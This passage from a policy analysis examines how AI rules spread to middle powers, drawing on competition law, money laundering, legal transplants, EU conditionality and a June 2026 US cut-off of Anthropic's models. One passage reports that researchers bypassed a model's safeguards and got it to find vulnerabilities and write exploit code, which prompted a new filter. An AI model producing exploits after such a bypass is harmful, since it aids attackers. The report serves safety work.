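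Similar provisions could also arise independently, so Bradford and colleagues looked for borrowed wording. They chose six phrases from European law and three from American law. Two people coded each statute, and a third settled disagreements. The most common European phrase, about agreements with the "object or effect" of restricting competition, appeared in 48 countries and the most common American one in 25, so Europe's lead did not depend only on having more phrases to match. Population, income and level of democracy were poor predictors of which countries leaned towards Europe, which makes it less likely that similar countries had reached similar answers on their own.

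### Why the European version spread

Bradford and colleagues divide the explanations into push and pull factors. The strongest push came from trade agreements. By 2010 the EU had signed 88 of them with non-members, and 64 required the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no competition statute before it negotiated its customs union with the EU. The 1995 agreement required it to make its competition rules compatible with the EU's, and it adopted a law with a phi of 0.46.

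They say that the United States rarely used this method, though 15 of its 18 trade agreements had some provision on competition, a higher share than the EU's. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the American one includes provisions of any kind. The clearest difference between the two exporters is that the EU signed almost five times as many agreements. American officials also preferred to keep competition law out of trade talks because they feared it would lose its focus on consumers. By contrast, Washington now puts limits on digital regulation into trade agreements.

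The size of the European market also encouraged other states to adopt European rules. Companies that already follow those rules to sell there have a reason to ask their own governments for the same ones, as in Bradford's wider theory of the Brussels effect.

Pull matters because European competition law also spread to countries that trade little with Europe. European law allows for goals besides efficiency, such as protecting small businesses, which helped governments win over domestic opponents. In 61 jurisdictions, the first competition law listed such goals. South Africa's law mentions raising the ownership stakes of historically disadvantaged groups. European law also spells out what is forbidden, while the American statutes leave much to the courts. An agency with few economists can apply a detailed rule more easily than a general one.

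EU competition law is also available in several languages. Ecuador copied Spain's law almost word for word and so adopted EU law indirectly. Some experts abroad told Bradford and colleagues that the American model seemed imperialist, while the EU seemed more neutral, "rightly or wrongly".

These explanations are provisional because the study measured how similar statutes were, while the reasons come from the record of agreements and from examples. To separate the EU's promotion of its law from other countries' own demand for it, researchers would have to compare countries before and after they signed agreements with the EU, and compare them with similar countries that never signed.

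The EU also lost some control over what it exported. European law bans excessive pricing, but European regulators rarely bring such cases, while Russia often does. A government that copies a rarely used provision can enforce it more often, and could do the same with a vaguely worded AI rule to discipline a company it dislikes.

The competition study found that European competition law, which dates from 1957, became a much more widely copied model than American law only after 1990. The small number of copies two years after the AI Act became law therefore isn't strong evidence that other countries won't copy it. But the AI Act lacks some of the features that made competition law easy to borrow. The core prohibitions of EU competition law fit into two treaty articles, whereas the AI Act has 113 articles. Countries that copied competition law in the 1990s could also look at decades of European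 decisions, but the AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed and have no such record.

Enforcement also differs between competition law and AI governance. If the EU blocks a merger, the companies cannot merge anywhere, but if it keeps an unsafe AI model out of Europe, the developer can still release it in Brazil.

### Did the recipients gain too?

In all three programmes the exporter had something to gain. There is less evidence on whether recipients gained, partly because most of these studies were designed to explain why rules spread.

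| Programme | The exporter's gain | The recipient's possible gain | What the main studies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supply | Stronger alliances, fewer nuclear-armed states, reactor sales | Civilian technology, fewer nuclear-armed neighbours | Agreements, commitment to the treaty, weapons programmes |
| Money laundering | Foreign banks that watch for criminals and terrorists | Escape from the list, records that could expose corruption | New laws, reactions to listing, ease of buying anonymous companies |
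| Competition law | Lower costs for its companies, wider acceptance of its economic ideas | A ready-made law, a free ride on the exporter's investigations | Provisions and wording of statutes up to 2010 |

The case that both exporter and recipients gained is strongest for nuclear supply, because most recipients shared the exporter's aim. A country's nuclear weapons threaten its neighbours more than they threaten the United States. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the treaty and its enforcement held back the spread of weapons, most non-nuclear states are safer for it, even though the superpowers were thinking about their alliances. But a state gains from its neighbours' restraint and must give up the bomb in return, so a government that did so while its rival built one would have been worse off. If Fuhrmann is right, the technology that came with the rules also undid some of the gain in safety.

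Competition law is harder to judge because Bradford and colleagues did not measure prices, market concentration or how agencies enforced the statutes. They acknowledge that the world may not be converging on the right standard. Countries could plausibly benefit from borrowing from a regulator whose investigations they can follow. South Korea, for instance, took up a case against Microsoft after the EU had ruled against it. Many recipients also seem to have chosen the European model because it suited their politics, which is some evidence that they expected to gain.

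The case that recipients benefit is weakest for money laundering. A government that complies regains access to foreign capital that it lost only because FATF listed it. Compared with having no list at all, the government has paid for an expensive system, and Sharman could not find its main intended benefit, a reduction in crime. The system might help against corruption, but only if the government chooses to use the new records to investigate its own officials, and FATF can't make that choice for it.

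## Whether imported rules make the recipient safer

Sharman could look for a fall in crime when he asked whether money-laundering rules worked. Nobody has yet checked the effects of AI rules in this way, and it is less obvious what to look for in a country that builds no frontier models.

For such a country, safety means that its residents suffer fewer or less serious harms from foreign models than they would under the fallback. These harms range from fraud with a cloned voice to an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. To prevent them, a government needs information about the models, such as which dangerous tasks they can perform and what has already gone wrong. It also needs power over someone who can reduce the risk, either the company that provides the model or the banks, hospitals and ministries that deploy it. Because prevention will sometimes fail, the government also needs people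 who can respond to an incident, for example by warning banks about a new kind of fraud. A foreign statute can help with the legal powers but doesn't provide the staff to respond to incidents.

How much a rule reduces harm depends on whether companies follow it and how much harm that prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law covers 60% of the harm from AI in a country, companies comply in half of the cases it covers, and compliance prevents 40% of the harm in those cases. The law then prevents 12% of the total harm (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). If compliance falls to 5% because the regulator has almost no staff, the law prevents 1.2%.

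### What twenty governments have adopted

The most detailed record of adoption comes from Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study of AI middle powers. It covers the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The team chose these jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the results may not hold for other countries.

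The researchers collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that either define general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it. For each relevant section, they recorded who is expected to do what, and with what legal force. They also recorded an absence whenever a full search on a subject found nothing, for a total of 382 provisions and 205 absences. A language model helped with about four-fifths of the records, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

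The study covers four areas of governance, which follow a risk from the first warning to the aftermath.

| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to look for serious risks | Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions, but fewer than a quarter of the provisions send the results to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Tests of models and checks on developers' claims | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law; 90 accept self-assessment |
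| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways to notice a breach | 127 bans, mostly on uses of AI; more than half name nobody to notice a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. France and Germany are among the ten because their binding rules on general-purpose AI come from the EU.

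Schwab and colleagues' best-known finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models. Their detailed results are inconsistent with this, because they list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The finding holds only if Article 30 requires something less than an evaluation. Even if it doesn't hold, at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

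Incident reporting is weak for a different reason. To work, a reporting duty must specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to a company that fails to report. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law and the third applies to Brazilian courts. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

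Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no legal power to act on the results. Voluntary testing can still make people safer, as when OpenAI fixed a flaw that the American testing centre had found, but it works only while the company is willing to cooperate.

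The bans mostly target harms that existing law already covered, such as sexual images of children and electoral deception. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Their count overstates the gap because they excluded defence and national security law, as well as general laws that never mention AI, such as bans on biological weapons, which also cover weapons designed with AI.

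The larger limitation is that the study codes only texts. The researchers did not observe whether anyone files reports, whether regulators read them, or whether fewer people get hurt. Jurisdictions with low scores can still compel companies in practice. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and in the UAE a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. A high-scoring jurisdiction may also have a binding law that nobody enforces. The EU ranks first partly because the researchers drew some of their scoring criteria from the AI Act. They also did not record which provisions came from abroad, so the 22% is not evidence that imported rules do better or worse than local ones.

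### South Korea, Brazil and Chile

Individual recipients show more clearly what happens to a template after it arrives. South Korea went furthest in law. Like the EU, it singles out the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them, but its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times higher. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls into the EU's strictest class but outside South Korea's. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer may try to rebut this. In South Korea, a model above the threshold must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity to fall into the strictest class.

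Only American and Chinese developers had crossed the Korean threshold by July 2026, so South Korea's strictest duties applied only to foreign companies. That could be industrial policy, but it also makes sense for safety if the largest models are the most dangerous. Enforcement is the weak point because the maximum fine of 30 million won gives a frontier developer little reason to change a model, although a company with customers and staff in Seoul may have other reasons to keep the government happy.

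The Korean law and its implementing decree are in force, but neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under separate guidelines for the financial sector, companies should immediately report an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the whole system, even if it hasn't happened yet. This goes further on near misses than the EU's Code, which leaves more to the developer's judgment. But the guidelines are voluntary and cover only finance. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for developers above the computing threshold, which Schwab and colleagues think may close part of the gap.

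Brazil's main AI bill keeps more of the European text, but it has been before the legislature since 2023 and was still in committee in July 2026, so it does not yet protect anyone. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025), the bill takes its framework from the AI Act and tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how it sorts systems by risk, requires an assessment before they reach the market and sets penalties.

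Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from criminal law, the electoral authority, and the body that governs the courts. The courts' resolution is unusually complete. It covers all four areas in the study, requires audits of the impact assessments for court AI, and gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. The electoral rules place duties on people who distribute synthetic campaign material. These institutions could act quickly because they already supervised courts and campaigns, but their rules are limited to those areas for the same reason. The rules don't protect, for example, a patient whose hospital relies on a faulty chatbot.

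Chile's experience is less encouraging for exporting a whole statute. One Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's AI bill closely followed the AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Meanwhile, the national consumer agency issued only a recommendation on transparency. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The evidence is one expert's account, and a label protects people from only a few harms. Still, the account describes a change in company behavior, which is rare in this literature.

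Bologa, at CEPA, counted Peru among the few countries that had passed laws similar to the AI Act. Yet Schwab and colleagues found no Peruvian definition of general-purpose AI and no rules on assessing models, evaluating them or reporting incidents. They found only prohibitions, in a criminal statute. Both accounts can be right, because a country can copy the European approach to high-risk uses without copying any of the duties on general-purpose models.

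### Why copied laws often fail

A legal transplant is a law that one country copies from another. The best-known statistical study of how transplants fare is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001; journal version 2003). Earlier researchers had compared 49 countries and concluded that those with English-style common law protected investors best. Some economists took this to mean that poor countries should import common law. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard used the same 49 countries to study which matters more, the law a country receives or the way it receives it.

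The researchers classed ten countries as origins, which had developed their formal legal systems largely on their own: England, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and the four Nordic countries in the sample. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They then divided these 39 by whether the country had adapted the law to local conditions or its people already knew the law's basic principles. Countries with neither advantage suffer from what the researchers call the "transplant effect".

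The argument is that people use a law when it makes sense to them, and their use of it creates pressure for competent courts and officials. Judges and lawyers then improve the law in response to the cases they see. If a law comes from abroad and nobody understands it, few people use it, so there is little pressure to develop the institutions around it.

In Berkowitz and colleagues' statistical analysis, how a country had received its law predicted the effectiveness of its legal institutions better than which legal family the law came from. The transplant effect also held back economic development, but only indirectly, by weakening those institutions. They mention Russia as a more recent case. It imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet Union, but companies kept violating shareholders' rights.

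The result carries over to AI only in part. Most of the 39 countries received entire legal systems, often from a colonial power, whereas Brazil's legislators chose to borrow from one European regulation. Colonised countries also differ from others in ways besides unfamiliar law, such as how their rulers taxed and exploited them, and these causes are hard to separate. But the mechanism is plausible for a single statute too. Chile's bill had almost no local demand, while Brazil's legislators at least adapted theirs to local concerns about rights. If the mechanism is right, a recipient should worry more about who at home would use the law than about whether the European or the American template is better.

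*Looking Like a State*, by the development researchers Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), gives a less innocent explanation. It argues that governments can gain money and respect by copying the form of a successful institution without its function, which it calls "isomorphic mimicry". In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission paid for a modern courthouse that was used only twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited. Mozambique adopted admirable budget laws and an advanced information system, but on a scorecard that donors use, it averaged a B for changes on paper and a C for what officials did in practice. The officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

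Mimicry persists because outsiders reward it. A donor can easily check whether a country has a data protection authority, but it takes years to find out whether the authority protects anyone. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also argue elsewhere that a government has less reason to improve if it keeps receiving aid and legitimacy without producing better results.

Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which a young organisation fails because it receives tasks beyond its capacity. A new AI regulator that has to judge frontier models, medical software and police cameras in its first year would be at risk of this. Capacity grows slowly, and the fifteen least capable states would need 672 years to match Singapore's at their average pace since independence. That figure is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, but it is a good reason to distrust a law that depends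 on experts arriving soon after it passes.

Pritchett and colleagues accept copying for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines, but object to it where thousands of officials have to use their judgment every day. AI rules address both kinds of problem. A security fix for a model works the same way in Peru as in the UK, and a common format for incident reports needs only modest changes. But deciding whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly requires people who know the local labour market and local discrimination law. An exporter that wants to make recipients safer would do best to start with the measures that need the least local judgment.

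### Should middle powers regulate developers?

A country with few regulators also has to decide where to use them. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should manage how people use AI and stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop it. He is writing for AI safety advocates, many of whom have campaigned for rules on developers in Europe and elsewhere.

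Leicht accepts that the rules for general-purpose models are the sounder part of the AI Act, and he considers the Code of Practice a good tool for applying them. But he worries that when a rule starts to hurt a frontier developer, the developer can ask the US administration for help, and Europeans then have to fear retaliation. He also questions how much transparency the EU adds to what California's law on frontier models already requires. He thinks foreign rules for technology companies worked best when few senior politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case.

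Leicht also argues that confronting Washington over frontier models is against a middle power's national interest, because the country would bear all the diplomatic consequences while the whole world shared the benefit. He would rather it invested in defences against misuse, since criminals may target rich countries whose governments have prepared poorly. He thinks it should also plan for the possibility that AI moves income from its workers to foreign companies it cannot tax.

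His prediction about enforcement has hardly been tested, because the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. His comparison with California is also weaker than it seems, because the US government is challenging state AI laws and a foreign country has no say in whether California keeps its own. A similar duty in EU law is useful in case California's law is repealed or struck down.

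Rules on deployment also have an obvious gap. A hospital that uses a chatbot will probably follow them, but a criminal who uses a model to attack the hospital will not. Leicht proposes strengthening the hospital's defences, which would work against every model, including open-weight ones that no regulator can recall. This is convincing for fraud and many cyberattacks, but less so for engineered pathogens, where a defence may take months to reach people and a safeguard in the model could prevent the attack.

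Schwab and colleagues point out that middle powers have largely made the shift that Leicht recommends, since most of their rules already concern deployment, public purchasing and online platforms. They argue that governments can close many of the remaining gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Often this means adding one missing part to an existing rule. For example, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, restricted some commercial uses of AI in 2023 but had no independent way to check compliance. In 2026 it added a scheme in which accredited bodies certify systems.

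Existing regulators can supply much of the missing power. Banks, for example, already answer to a financial supervisor that can reach and punish them. Governments are also large customers, and Japan's purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to show evidence of testing before a system goes into use and again after a major update. Neither method requires a new statute or a frontier developer based in the country.

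However, an old reporting duty still covers only the events it was written for. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported to anyone if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. A government can also learn through local rules that a foreign model is dangerous but have no means of getting the model changed.

The EU's Code of Practice might help make a recipient country safer at little cost. Iradukunda, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, suggests that a country keep its own database of serious incidents, organise it by the Code's categories of harm and share it with the European AI Office. The country would pay for a database and a few analysts, and would in effect rely on the office's powers to investigate developers and demand safeguards.

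How much protection this would bring depends partly on whether developers apply the Code's safeguards outside Europe, and partly on European priorities. The AI Office has good reason to act on a report from Nairobi about a model that could help someone make a weapon, because Europeans use the same model. It has much less reason if the model gives dangerous medical advice only in Swahili. Iradukunda acknowledges that in such partnerships the side with more resources tends to set the agenda and the methods.

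### The cost to poorer recipients, and who writes the rules

ITIF, the Washington think tank that also dislikes the spread of competition law, takes a harder line. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* urges poorer countries to reject wholesale adoption of EU-style AI rules and to develop flexible rules with their neighbours. This is a policy position, and much of the evidence for it comes from data protection law.

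The best of that evidence concerns "adequacy" decisions, in which the European Commission certifies that another country protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there freely. One study that ITIF cites found that countries with this status gained up to 14% in digital trade. Kenya adopted a law much like the EU's, with European support, and the EU later praised it as a model. When ITIF wrote, Kenya had borne the costs of the law but still had no adequacy decision, which was the main commercial reward for adopting it. Only two of the sixteen decisions then in operation, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South.

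Copying the AI Act is an even worse deal, because it doesn't give a country easier access to the European market. But Kenyans may have gained some privacy from their data law, which ITIF does not count in its argument about trade.

ITIF's figures are larger but are weaker evidence. It reports that restrictions on data cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The EU's data protection law took effect only in 2018, so the losses can't have come from copying it. The same study found similar harm in China and Russia, which were not following the EU. The figures may show that laws forcing companies to keep data in the country are harmful, but they do not measure the cost of an EU-style AI law.

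ITIF also mostly counts lost innovation, which doesn't show whether a rule protects people. A rule can slow down startups and still save people from fraud. For a poor country, it is more useful to compare the rule with what else the same staff could do for safety, such as running an emergency team for cyberattacks.

Okolo and Raji also worry about poor fit, but they don't share ITIF's aversion to regulation. They object that rich countries wrote most of the rules without the "Global Majority", their term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is the clearest example. Five Latin American states took part in the negotiations, but as of July 2025 none of the sixteen signatories was a Global Majority country. No African state negotiated the text, and Schwab and colleagues note that Ghana and Cameroon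 became observers on the committee only after the text was adopted.

This objection about fairness also bears on safety, because people who help to write a rule can tell the others which risks they face. The African Union's 2024 strategy lists electronic waste, data centres' water use and the erosion of local knowledge among the risks of AI. None of these is prominent in the European system of risk levels. States that take part in the drafting can also adapt a law before it arrives, whereas Berkowitz and colleagues found that successful recipients had adapted laws afterwards.

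Local authorship doesn't guarantee a good law. The African Union's strategy isn't binding, and Okolo and Raji criticise one of Nigeria's own bills for lacking risk categories and technical detail. Poorer countries also don't always want lighter rules than rich ones. Schwab and colleagues found the most demanding duties on developers outside the EU in bills from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. Kenya's bill would create a commissioner with enforcement powers, which very few specialised AI bodies in the twenty jurisdictions have. The bill will make Kenyans safer only if parliament passes it and then funds enough staff to use those powers.

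## What limits or enables an exporter's influence

An imported rule can protect people only if a government adopts and keeps it. The best-developed account of when governments do so comes from the enlargement of the EU, in which the EU required candidate countries to adopt its laws before joining.

### When a government accepts the bargain

In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier draw on case studies from Central and Eastern Europe to set out their external-incentives model. In this model, the EU offers another government a reward for meeting its conditions, and that government is free to refuse. It accepts if it thinks the reward, given the chance of not receiving it, outweighs the domestic burden of complying.

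The government adopts the rules when *pR* > *C*, where *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost of compliance and *p* is the credibility of the promise (from 0 to 1). If the reward is worth 10 and compliance costs 4, the government adopts the rules only when it puts credibility above 0.4. At 0.5, for example, it expects a reward of 5 and adopts them, but at 0.3 it expects only 3 and refuses.

Now suppose a rival exporter offers something worth 2 after costs, and the government can accept only one offer. It will choose the first only if 10*p* − 4 exceeds 2, so the threshold for *p* rises to 0.6.

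| Credibility of the promise | Expected gain after costs | Choice without a rival | Choice with a rival offering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 | Refuse | Take the rival's offer |
| 0.5 | 1 | Adopt | Take the rival's offer |
| 0.7 | 3 | Adopt | Adopt |

A government must also believe that it won't get the reward if it refuses. Suppose the reward is worth 10 and complying costs 4. If the government sees a 90% chance of the reward when it complies and a 60% chance when it doesn't, complying raises its expected reward by only 3, so it would refuse even though it trusts the promise.

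Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, point out that the promise of a reward and the threat to withhold it can conflict. An exporter that hardly needs the other state can easily withhold the reward, but for the same reason it may never deliver it. They add that conditions work better when they are clear and the reward is close.

In the model, cost means what the government loses, which can differ a good deal from what the country loses. A rule that helps most residents may still bring down a governing coalition. A government may also welcome foreign conditions because they help it push through a reform it already wanted.

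### What the enlargement studies found

Before the EU offered membership to the Central and Eastern European countries, its influence on their laws was limited and selective. After the offer, its conditions became the main reason those laws changed. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) looked for the same pattern in 36 countries to the EU's east and south between 1988 and 2004. They found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return for political reform, which they contrasted with the effects of lesser incentives.

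Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's later review compares four settings. The table puts their ratings into words.

| Setting | Size of the incentive | Credibility | Cost to the government | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe before joining | Very large | High | Mixed | Good |
| The same countries afterwards, single-market law | Small | High | Low | Good |
| The same countries afterwards, democracy | Large | Weak threat | High | Poor |
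| The Western Balkans and Turkey before joining | Very large | Weak promise | High | Poor |

Most new members complied with single-market law better than the model's inventors had expected. Between 2008 and 2015, most of them received fewer formal warnings from the Commission than most older members did, although the inventors had expected them to slacken once they had their reward, EU membership. Poland was the main exception. One study in the review found that countries complied better if they had built specialised offices to carry out EU law before they joined. The EU can also take members to court and have them fined, so the good record doesn't prove that they had come to like the rules.

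Democracy weakened in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 as their governments concentrated power, and the EU could do little about it. The EU can suspend a member's rights, but only if all the other members first agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values. The EU had more success where Hungary had also broken ordinary EU law, for example by forcing judges to retire early. Even then, Hungary compensated the judges instead of reinstating them.

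Turkey and Macedonia (now North Macedonia) both reformed early on, but slid backwards after the promise of EU membership lost credibility. Greece had blocked Macedonia's membership talks over the country's name, while Austria and France had announced that they would hold referendums on Turkish membership. Turkey's backsliding has another explanation too. Its governing party had its own reasons to want the early reforms, which weakened the old state establishment, and needed them less once it was secure in power.

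Large, near-term rewards still influenced governments. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal when the start of EU membership talks depended on the arrest of one general, and Serbia began a dialogue with Kosovo when its own EU membership bid was at stake.

The review is fairly strong evidence that credibility matters, since it covers both many countries and changes within the same country over time. It is a weaker test of the whole model, because the people who built the model also wrote the review, and it is easy to decide that a promise wasn't credible after it has failed.

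No exporter offers anything close to EU membership in return for an AI law, and the EU offers no reward at all for copying the AI Act. The model predicts that, without a reward, only governments that want such a law for their own reasons will pass one. Few governments have copied the Act so far, which fits the prediction, but that may simply be because the Act is complicated and new.

### Credibility and the June 2026 cut-off

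The United States offers other countries access to the best AI, but in June 2026 it withdrew that access without warning. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

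Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. It then trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right about the other models, the order did little to make people abroad safer.

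The order also gave foreign buyers reason to worry about losing access to AI models. American controls had for years focused on chips and the tools behind AI rather than on access to AI itself, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Stanciuc (2026) called the order a reversal in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

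Under the external-incentives model, the order's most damaging feature was that it ignored how partners had behaved. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost access along with everybody else. A country has little reason to meet an exporter's conditions if doing so doesn't protect its access.

European officials and researchers reacted sharply. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the words "wake-up call" in its headline. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to Sevenard and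 Cook's *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the Commission concedes in the plan that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

The researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted it to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats are important because a contract with Anthropic alone wouldn't have helped in June, when the company wanted to keep serving its customers but its government stopped it.

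It is harder to show that anyone acted on the alarm. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European companies still preferred performance to independence, citing partnerships that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google Cloud. But both signed in May, before the cut-off, so the deals aren't evidence of how firms responded to it. The article also appeared while the models were still unavailable, which is too soon for a company to have changed suppliers.

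Governments' behaviour later in the year is better evidence. In November, nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, and Qatar agreed to a large purchase of American chips, so the shutdown evidently didn't drive these governments away.

It may still have harmed American credibility. In the worked example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 changes nothing for a government with no rival offer, because 0.5 is still above the threshold of 0.4. But after the same fall, the exporter would lose a government that had a rival offer worth 2. The damage may therefore stay hidden until someone else can supply a comparable model. It might show up sooner in new contracts, if buyers start to insist on a second supplier.

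Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This gave foreign partners less reason to dismiss the order as one episode in the US government's quarrel with Anthropic. In that quarrel, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by blacklisting it as a supplier. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning. Foreign customers can likewise conclude that they could suddenly lose access to these products.

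Clearer rules for future cut-offs would help. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). It would rate each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. If Washington tied its orders to such a scale, a hospital in Jakarta could at least guess which jailbreaks might lead Washington to cut off its software.

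So far, the arrangements that came out of the dispute mostly concern the US government. Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks and computing power for its tests. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations first, with government approval, while talks continued about its international partners. Other countries got Fable 5 back but received no assurance about any future order.

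### Rival suppliers and hedging

A state hedges when it keeps ties with rival exporters to avoid depending on one. Indonesia, for example, has a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States and a founding seat in China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Malaysia has made the same two commitments, and Kazakhstan belongs to both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica.

The model should be corrected slightly, because a rival offer raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only if the government has to choose between the two. If it can accept both, each offer only has to leave it better off than declining would, and the threshold stays at 0.4. Indonesia's two commitments are compatible because the American text mainly limits what Indonesia may do to American companies, while the Chinese organisation asks for little beyond membership dues.

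A country can hedge between the United States and China more easily in its diplomacy than in the equipment it buys. A ministry that buys a package from the American AI Exports Program has to keep its Chinese contractor out of that project. The government can buy a Chinese system for another ministry, but then it has to train staff on both systems and maintain both, which a poor country may not be able to afford.

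The nuclear agreements give mixed evidence on whether rivals improve a recipient's terms. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both had other suppliers, but only the Saudis got lenient terms from Washington. The exporter's share of the recipient's trade also matters. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that the EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade in 2016, compared with 5.5% for China and 4.7% for Russia. They conclude that these rivals could do little to undercut the EU's conditions.

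The evidence is even weaker for AI. Nobody has shown that Indonesia got better terms from Washington because Beijing was also interested. Indonesia's membership in the Chinese organisation did not visibly harm it either, since the American chip rule of November 2026 placed the same licence requirement on Indonesia as on Singapore, which is not a founding member.

Competition between exporters can also weaken the rules. An exporter that faces a threshold of 0.6 can raise its credibility, increase the reward or ask for less. If asking for less cuts the recipient's cost from 4 to 2, the threshold falls back to 0.4. Everyone gains if the dropped requirement was paperwork that protected nobody. If it was an inspection or a safety test, the recipient government gets a better deal but its residents get less protection.

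Open-weight models give hedging states another way to avoid depending on an exporter, since nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. But after the June shutdown, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing them. A downloaded model also stays the same while attackers' models improve.

### Regulatory capacity

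Exporters also need institutions that can enforce their demands. The political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman made this argument in the *Journal of European Public Policy* (2007), objecting that market size alone couldn't explain Europe's growing influence on global rules. *Even Giants Need a Club* (2005), an earlier version, gives the reasoning in detail.

One definition of regulatory capacity is the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce a set of market rules. It consists of expertise, a clear division of authority so that agencies don't compete with one another, and the legal power to punish. A foreign company could lose more by ignoring a rule in a bigger market, but how likely the regulator is to notice and act depends on its capacity.

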